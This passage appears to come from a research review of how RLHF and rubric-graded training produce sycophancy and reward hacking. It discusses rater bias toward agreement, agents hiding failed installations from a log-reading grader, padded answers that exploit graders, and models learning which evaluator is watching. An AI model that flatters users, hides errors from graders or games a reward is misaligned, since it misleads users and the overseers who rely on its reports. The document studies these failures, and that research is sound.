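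Suppose agreeing answers have a reward of 1, correcting answers have a reward of 0, and the starting model agrees 30% of the time. With λ = 1, training raises agreement to 54%. If the model instead starts at 1%, agreement rises to only 2.7%. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the problem is effectively eliminated when the starting model is confident in its own knowledge. But this holds only while the penalty is fairly strong. With λ = 0.1, training raises the same model's agreement from 1% to 99.6%.

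When optimization is weak (large λ), exp(r/λ) is close to 1 + r/λ, so agreement rises if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones. Under stronger optimization, the few highest-scoring answers matter more than the average. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while one in a hundred correcting answers scores 3 and the rest score 0. A model that starts out agreeing half the time then agrees 70% of the time at λ = 1 but only 20% at λ = 1/3.

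Best-of-N sampling follows a similar rule but uses each answer's rank by reward instead of its exponentiated reward. In the same example, agreement falls from 96% with N = 8 to 73% with N = 64 and 8% with N = 500. A developer who tested only weak or only strong optimization could get the direction wrong.

### From raters' choices to a tilted reward

To trace the reward back to raters, Shapira and colleagues consider mixed pairs, which contain one agreeing and one correcting answer. The mixed-pair bias is the average log-odds that raters pick the agreeing answer:

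B = average of ln[P(agreeing answer wins) / P(correcting answer wins)]

With unlimited data and raters who follow the Bradley–Terry formula, B equals the mean reward of answers that agree with the user minus the mean reward of answers that correct the user. If B is positive, weak optimization makes the model more sycophantic.

B can be negative even if raters prefer agreement in most pairs. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers are mild endorsements, which beat correcting answers 60% of the time. The other 10% are embarrassing and win only 1% of the time. Raters then prefer the agreeing answer in nine pairs out of ten and pick it 54% of the time overall. But a 60% win rate corresponds to log-odds of only 0.41, while a 1% win rate corresponds to −4.6. The average is −0.09, so correcting answers have the higher mean reward.

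This exception offers little protection in practice. If the model starts by agreeing half the time, weak optimization lowers agreement by at most 0.05 percentage points. Once λ falls below about 10, agreement rises instead, reaching 57% at λ = 1. Training quickly eliminates the embarrassing answers, and the mild endorsements that remain score higher than corrections.

Shapira and colleagues also bound the damage when the Bradley–Terry formula doesn't fit raters' choices:

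difference in mean reward ≥ B − ε / (δ(1 − δ))

Here ε is the fitted model's average error in predicting choice probabilities on mixed pairs, and all real and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. With ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.1, the bound guarantees a tilt toward agreement once B exceeds 0.22, a win rate of about 56%. With δ = 0.01, B has to exceed 2.0, a win rate of about 88%. The guarantee is therefore weak if raters find some pairs very easy.

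In their counterexample, the raters' preferences form a cycle. B is 0.32, mainly because one agreeing answer beats one correcting answer 98% of the time, but the fitted reward favors correction by 0.07. A Bradley–Terry fit reproduces each answer's total wins, and agreeing answers win only 48% of their comparisons with correcting answers. When the Bradley–Terry formula fits the raters' choices badly, the plain win rate may therefore predict the reward better than B does.

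Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that keeps agreement from rising is λ × ln(m₁/m₀), where m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(r/λ) for agreeing and correcting answers. In the example with mild endorsements, this is 0.30 at λ = 1. They prove that, of all policies no more sycophantic than the starting model, the resulting policy is the closest in KL divergence to the one ordinary RLHF produces. But the method requires a reliable detector of agreement with false beliefs, and the model could learn to exploit that detector too.

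### What the experiments measured

To measure how often reward models score agreement above accuracy, the researchers used factual questions to which a user had added a mistaken guess or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to be accurate. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons, scored the answers. On 30–40% of prompts, the answers written to support the user had the higher average score.

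Shapira and colleagues acknowledge a confounder in the measurement. The two sets of instructions may have produced different styles as well as different verdicts, and the researchers did not control for length or tone. A reward model that gives higher scores to encouraging language would appear to reward agreement.

They then divided the prompts by the direction of this tilt and applied best-of-N sampling to a different language model. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favored agreement and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. Some match was almost inevitable because the same rewards defined the groups and selected the answers. The result is still useful because it shows that a tilt measured on one model's instructed answers carried over to another model's spontaneous ones. An RLHF-trained version of the second model was also more sycophantic than the original.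 The researchers report this for all prompts together, so it doesn't show whether the increase came from the prompts where the reward favored agreement.

None of these experiments measured B, because no raters took part. The link from raters' choices to the reward therefore rests on the proofs and on earlier findings that people tend to prefer responses that match a user's beliefs. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may like supportive answers even when they know the user is wrong, or that they may share the user's mistake. Only a shared mistake can lead to deceptive inflation, because a rater who knows the user is wrong has no false belief to exploit. If shared mistakes matter, the bias should be strongest when people label answers to their own prompts, as ChatGPT users do when they click thumbs-up. This conjecture is untested. A direct test would randomly assign either the prompt's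 author or someone else to label the same answers.

Unlike Lang and colleagues' model, this one needs no hidden information, since a rater can see the whole answer and still prefer agreement. It also allows for limited optimization and needs only a way to tell agreement from correction, not numerical true returns. But it still assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give each answer any score. Its predictions about raters therefore leave out exploitation, although the covariance formula applies to any learned reward, including a faulty one.

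Shapira and colleagues see their analysis as support for replacing human feedback with explicit rules or AI oversight, but AI graders can have the same bias. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted rewards to AI models' preferences under a written constitution that discourages sycophancy. The fitted reward still favored sycophancy when the preferences came from Gemma, but not when they came from GPT-OSS.

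### A wrong model inside the agent

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) offers a rival explanation, in which sycophancy persists because the AI misunderstands what earns approval. Their agent chooses between agreeing with a mistaken user, which earns approval with probability p_S, and being honest, which earns it with probability p_H. The agent wrongly assumes that the two probabilities add up to 1, so it treats every approval of agreement as evidence that honesty is less likely to be approved.

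Suppose p_S = 0.6 and p_H = 0.9. An agent with a correct model would be honest. But an agent that always agrees sees 60% approval, infers that honesty would earn only 40%, and keeps agreeing. If the same agent started out honest, it would stay honest. If both probabilities are below 0.5, the agent keeps switching, because whatever it is doing looks worse than the alternative. Honesty is the only stable outcome when p_H > 0.5 > p_S, a much stricter condition than p_H > p_S.

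In a second model, an agent can deceive but risks getting caught. If every level of risk it considers possible is too low to deter it, no amount of experience will make it stop deceiving.

The researchers tested both formal models on six language models, including GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek-V3.2. In the sycophancy test, each language model repeatedly chose to agree or correct, and saw its ten most recent choices and their rewards. The language models were reliably honest when p_H > 0.5 > p_S, varied widely when both probabilities were high, and switched most often when both were low. In the deception test, system prompts set the language models' beliefs about the risk of getting caught. Those with an overconfident prompt kept deceiving even when they were almost certain to get caught.

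These experiments did not change the models' weights, so the models learned only from the text in their context. The findings are therefore more relevant to a deployed agent that adapts to feedback during a conversation than to RLHF. The deception results may also largely measure how closely models follow a system prompt.

RLHF also lacks the feature that creates the trap. If raters compare an agreeing answer directly with an honest one, exactly one wins, so the two probabilities add up to 1, as the agent assumes. The trap requires raters to approve each answer separately, for example by clicking a thumbs-up. Even then, standard training samples both kinds of answer and makes the better-rewarded kind more likely, rather than inferring the value of honesty from the approval of agreement. With approval rates of 0.6 for agreement and 0.9 for honesty, it would move toward honesty from any starting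 point that included some honest answers.

The policy might improve very slowly, however. In a simple policy with two answers, the rate of change is proportional to the product of their probabilities, so a model that agrees 95% of the time improves about a fifth as fast as one that agrees half the time. More generally, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that even a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy arbitrarily slowly if it barely separates the outputs the policy is likely to produce. A developer who stopped such a run early might wrongly conclude that the policy was stuck.

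Researchers could test the two accounts against each other by using rewards where p_H > p_S > 0.5 to train copies of a model with different initial rates of agreement. Shapira and colleagues' theory predicts that every copy becomes more honest, while Xu and colleagues' predicts that the most agreeable copies stay sycophantic.

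## Rubrics and AI graders in place of a rater's own judgment

Lang and colleagues defend modeling a single rater partly by arguing that a written standard may guide raters' choices. Many developers now turn such a standard into a rubric, a written list of criteria for scoring an answer, and have an AI model apply it, so the labels no longer come from people.

### How instructions change human labels

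Detailed instructions can make raters agree more. In an experiment from *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021), three groups judged whether posts were hateful. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.20 among people who gave their personal opinion, 0.15 among those given only a short definition of hate speech, and 0.78 among those given detailed guidelines. A brief instruction such as "choose the more helpful reply" may therefore do little to make raters agree.

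Splitting a vague question into parts also raises agreement somewhat. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers who judged helpfulness and safety separately agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave one overall preference. The developers, rather than the raters, then choose how to balance the two during training.

Even experts with a shared rubric can disagree badly. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists score 360 AI responses on eight factors. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from the responses rather than the raters, was between 0.09 and 0.30. This number can be low because the responses are similar in quality, but some psychiatrists also scored consistently higher than others, by up to 1.69 points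 on a five-point scale. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Interviews suggested that they were applying different clinical philosophies, which prioritized safety, keeping the person engaged, or cultural context. Three raters are too few to estimate how often experts disagree this much under a shared rubric.

Raters may also read the same word differently. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Asking the same rater twice wouldn't reveal this, since each can apply their own meaning consistently. The researchers don't measure how common the problem is, for "helpful" or for "honest", so the psychiatrists' interviews are more direct evidence of it.

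A checklist can change a judgment even if it lists exactly what the rule contains. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) made up rules for clothing, school meals, pet dogs and online comments, each banning three features. Some participants said only whether each feature was present, and the researchers counted any banned feature as a violation. Others saw the rule and judged whether the item broke it. The checklist produced more violation labels in all four settings. The difference was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and 15 to 20 for meals and dogs. Telling the checklist group what the features were for did not remove the difference.

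AI graders have trouble with general standards too. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), three AI models judged whether answers complied with OpenAI's model spec, and their agreement was only 0.42. For example, one answer gave educational examples of how loan underwriting algorithms work. Claude 4 Sonnet judged the answer compliant, while o3 found a violation because the answer lacked a disclaimer about financial advice. Agreement may be higher on ordinary requests than in a stress test.

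Lang and colleagues' defense therefore works best for written standards detailed enough to settle individual cases. But the more cases a document settles, the less the labels reflect the rater's own values, and the model's "true return" becomes whatever the document specifies.

### Training against a rubric

Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, describe a constitution as general criteria for every prompt and a rubric as criteria for a particular prompt. A medical rubric might give credit for listing three symptoms and for advising the user to see a doctor. An AI grader decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is

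score = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

If a criterion describes something undesirable, an answer that avoids it receives the criterion's weight. The usual algorithm, GRPO, samples several answers to the same prompt and makes those with above-average scores more likely.

The parts of the formal model have the following counterparts.

| Human-rater model | Rubric-based training |
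|---|---|
| What the rater sees | The prompt, the answer and the rubric, sometimes with a reference answer |
| The rater's beliefs | The grader's verdict on each criterion |
| Apparent return | The weighted share of criteria that the grader credits |
| True return | Either the score that correct verdicts would give, or the answer's overall value |

Some of the idealizations fit an AI grader better than a person. The grader scores answers directly, so there is no need for the Boltzmann formula. It can score every answer produced in training, so no reward model has to extrapolate from a sample. It also doesn't get tired. Its way of reading an answer, like the belief matrix, stays fixed while the policy changes, unless the developers replace the grader.

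The true return has two possible counterparts because a score can go wrong in two ways:

score − overall value = (score − correct rubric score) + (correct rubric score − overall value)

The first difference is the grader's error. The second comes from the rubric and remains even if the grader is perfect.

Suppose a rubric for the CUDA agent gives a weight of 1 to installing the drivers, 10 to installing CUDA and 5 to having no failed installations, and the grader reads only the log. If the drivers install but CUDA fails, showing the error scores 1 out of 16. Hiding it scores 6 if the grader assumes that a log with no error means nothing failed, and 1 otherwise. A suspicious enough human rater would prefer the visible error, but a suspicious grader using this rubric can at most score the two equally. If the rubric also gives a weight of 5 to reporting the result of every command, showing the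 error scores 6 out of 21. Hiding it then scores higher only if the grader awards, on average, more than 5 of the 10 points for reporting results and having no failed installations.

Giving an AI grader more information can make its grades less accurate. In tasks that involve images, a grader that can see the image may work out the answer itself and then credit a response that never states it. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, therefore hide the image from the grader. When a program can check the answer, the grader only extracts the value from the response, without seeing the correct one, and the program compares the two. In their audits, these measures reduced false credit. An AI grader can confuse what is true with what the response says, unlike the rater in the formal model, who makes no errors when they see everything.

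### Grader error and missing criteria

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the two kinds of error separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, on about 12,500 medical prompts or 19,800 science prompts, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate and expensive GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded the same answers with the same rubrics, so any difference in score came from the grader.

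With the weak grader, the training score rose sharply while the panel's score rose much less and then leveled off. Every 25 steps, the researchers measured the share of the grader's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. With the weak grader, this share grew from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed at 15–21% in medicine and 19–28% in science. Random errors could explain part of the growth with the weak grader, because a grader that errs at random credits some unmet criteria at every check, and these make up more of the new credits once real improvement slows. But random errors wouldn't keep pushing the training score up.

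The graders mostly failed in three ways, each about equally common. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a multi-part requirement, treated something implied as if the answer had stated it, or accepted a claim that matched the requirement only in topic. The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions.

The panel can also be wrong. The strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B, scored about 80 out of 100 on a measure of accuracy against the verdicts of medical and science experts, and the panel members scored 79 to 81. Some of the strong grader's apparent errors may therefore be mistakes by the panel. The evidence against the weak grader is firmer because it scored only 74 to 76. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with physician-written rubrics, the score of the model trained with the weak grader peaked at step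 200 and then lost a quarter of its improvement.

To study the rubric itself, Mahmoud and colleagues compared a model's medical answers from before and after training with the strong grader. With the rubric, the panel of three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the same panel preferred the starting model on 78.4%. The panel's ratings without the rubric, on a seven-point scale, show how the answers had changed.

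| Quality | Starting model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something in an answer, and less than 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. Over training, the average answer grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. As answers to a prompt met more of the inclusion criteria, they also made more false claims, although the proportion of claims that were false barely changed.

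The judges without the rubric still had instructions to rate conciseness and relevance, count false claims, and score a short accurate answer above a long one with several errors. These instructions amount to a second rubric that penalizes what the first one omitted. The experiment therefore shows clearly that training toward one standard can lower performance on another, but without human judges it is weaker evidence that readers would find the answers worse. On HealthBench's prompts, where avoiding problems carries 22.5% of the weight, the overall rating fell by only 0.24. This fits the explanation that the rubrics penalized too little, although the prompts also differed.

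### Planted biases and dropped criteria

Real graders have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a model is exploiting. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore introduced known biases by adding 0.5 to an ordinary grader's score whenever an answer had a chosen feature: certain words, a phrase of blessing, self-praise, or a particular format. They tested each feature on two datasets, using the small model Qwen3-4B.

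The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478, and never did so in the other two during the run. The formal model considers only the policy with the highest score, which would collect the bonus in all eight settings unless including the feature lowered the rest of the score by more than the bonus added. A real model first has to produce the feature by chance. Among the six cases, which are too few to establish a pattern firmly, exploitation began earlier for features that tended to accompany good answers early in training, perhaps because training for quality made those features more common.

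Training with the bonus for self-praise lowered the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without a planted bias raised it to 47.4.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested a simple remedy in *Rubric Dropout*. They ignored a random part of each rubric at every training step, so a trick that satisfied one criterion didn't earn a reward every time. They used GPT-4o-mini as the training grader and checked the results with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger grader that costs 20 times as much. Without dropout, the medical score from Sonnet for an 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o-mini rose to 72%. Late in training, every science answer reached the length limit, and most of the text was repeated headings and placeholder lists.

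Dropping about half the criteria raised the average late score from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. The formal model would predict almost no benefit. Yang and colleagues show that, before GRPO's final rescaling, random dropout changes only the scale of the average advantage of one answer over another, so the best policy should be the same. They suggest that dropout works by adding noise, which slows the learning of tricks that depend on a single criterion.

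Dropout reduced the decline but didn't prevent it, and it had little effect on the peak. A developer who could regularly check results with the stronger grader could do about as well by stopping at the peak. The stronger grader also worked from rubrics, so the experiment doesn't show whether dropout helps when the rubric is missing something. If a rubric has no penalty for false claims, grading with a random part of it won't add one.

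### Deception, padding and omission

The choice of true return determines which of these failures are deceptive in the formal sense. If the true return is the score that correct verdicts would give, and the reference policy is the starting model, then training with a weak grader produces deceptive inflation, because the grader's score and its average overestimate both rise. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the training grader rarely denied credit that the stronger grader would have given, so nearly all of the gap between them was overestimation. The trained model is not necessarily worse than the starting one. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the weak grader, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.36, so the model improved even though the weak grader overestimated it more.

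Padding is different because the grader can be right about every criterion. If the rubric defines the true return, the grader doesn't overestimate the answer, so there is no deception. If the true return is instead overall quality, as rated by the judges without the rubric, the trained model scores higher on the rubric than the starting model but has a lower true return. The arithmetic behind Lang and colleagues' theorem then implies deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, depending on how the rubric and quality scales are aligned, which nobody has specified. Neither term fits well, since the grader has no false belief about the answer and was grading something narrower than quality. A user who believes one of the extra false claims is deceived in the ordinary sense, but the formal model includes only the rater's beliefs about value.

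The same omission can earn credit through a grader's error or a fault in the rubric, depending on what the rubric rewards. If the rubric rewards the CUDA agent for having no failed installations, a grader that gives credit after a failure because the log shows no errors is wrong, and hiding the failure counts as deceptive inflation. If the rubric instead rewards a log with no error messages, the grader is right and the rubric is at fault.

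Wang and colleagues' planted phrases show the opposite mismatch, in which a model meets the formal definition of deceptive inflation without deceiving anyone. The bonus for a blessing is an overestimate relative to the ordinary score, so a model that learns to earn it meets the definition, although the blessing misleads no one.

### Telling the model who is grading

A policy might also learn what kind of evaluator it faces and adjust its behavior. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) try to use this in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* by describing the evaluator's weakness in each training prompt. At deployment, the prompt instead describes an evaluator without that weakness, in the hope that the model will behave as such an evaluator would want.

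In a test of sycophancy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was given a one-digit addition problem with a user's answer and asked whether the answer was right. The model earned a reward of 1 for correcting a wrong answer and s for endorsing it, where s was the evaluator's suggestibility, which varied between 0.5 and 1.5 and appeared as a label in the prompt. At test time the label gave a suggestibility of 0%. The false-positive rate, used as the measure of sycophancy, averaged 21.6%, compared with 47.9% after training without labels and 47.6% after training with shuffled labels. The 21.6% is an average over nine runs. The model learned to follow the label in six of them and remained sycophantic in the other three.

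The result with shuffled labels shows that the model was using the content of the labels. It also endorsed more wrong answers when the label described a more suggestible evaluator. But the test was easier than it looks, because correcting the user received more reward whenever s was below 1. Training had already rewarded honesty under the stricter labels, and the 0% label only continued the pattern. If s was spread evenly over its range, a model without labels received the same average reward for endorsing wrong answers as for correcting them. That may be why training without labels left the original false-positive rate of 47.4% almost unchanged. A harder test would use only evaluators with s above 1, who all prefer agreement.

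The other experiment comes closer to this. Harris and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on political texts labeled with four slants, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, and then asked it for unbiased texts. Its responses were even-handed 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% when it was trained without labels. The model had scored 82.0% before this training, however, so the labels only limited the harm done by biased data.

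These labels require only a rough description of the evaluator, rather than the whole belief matrix that Lang and colleagues' belief-aware learning requires, but someone still has to know the evaluator's weakness. Training with these labels also teaches the model to treat suggestible evaluators differently, as the chatbot in Williams and colleagues' simulation learned to do with gullible users. A deployed model that noticed signs of a suggestible user might therefore become sycophantic again.

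### Where people still do the rating

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that preference data may matter less as developers rely more on checkable answers and synthetic feedback, but point out that it remains central to safety training, personalization and evaluation. The human-rater model fits best when users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, a signal that OpenAI added to its training in 2025. These users follow no rubric and judge by what they see and believe. The model also fits annotators who compare an agent's finished work without reading everything it did.

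People also influence AI graders indirectly. Physicians wrote the HealthBench rubrics, and Mahmoud and colleagues used experts' verdicts to check their graders. A person's false belief then enters once, as a criterion, instead of separately in each label. If a physician writes a criterion that rewards a mistaken claim, the grader will reward that claim in every answer, and a more accurate grader will do so more reliably.
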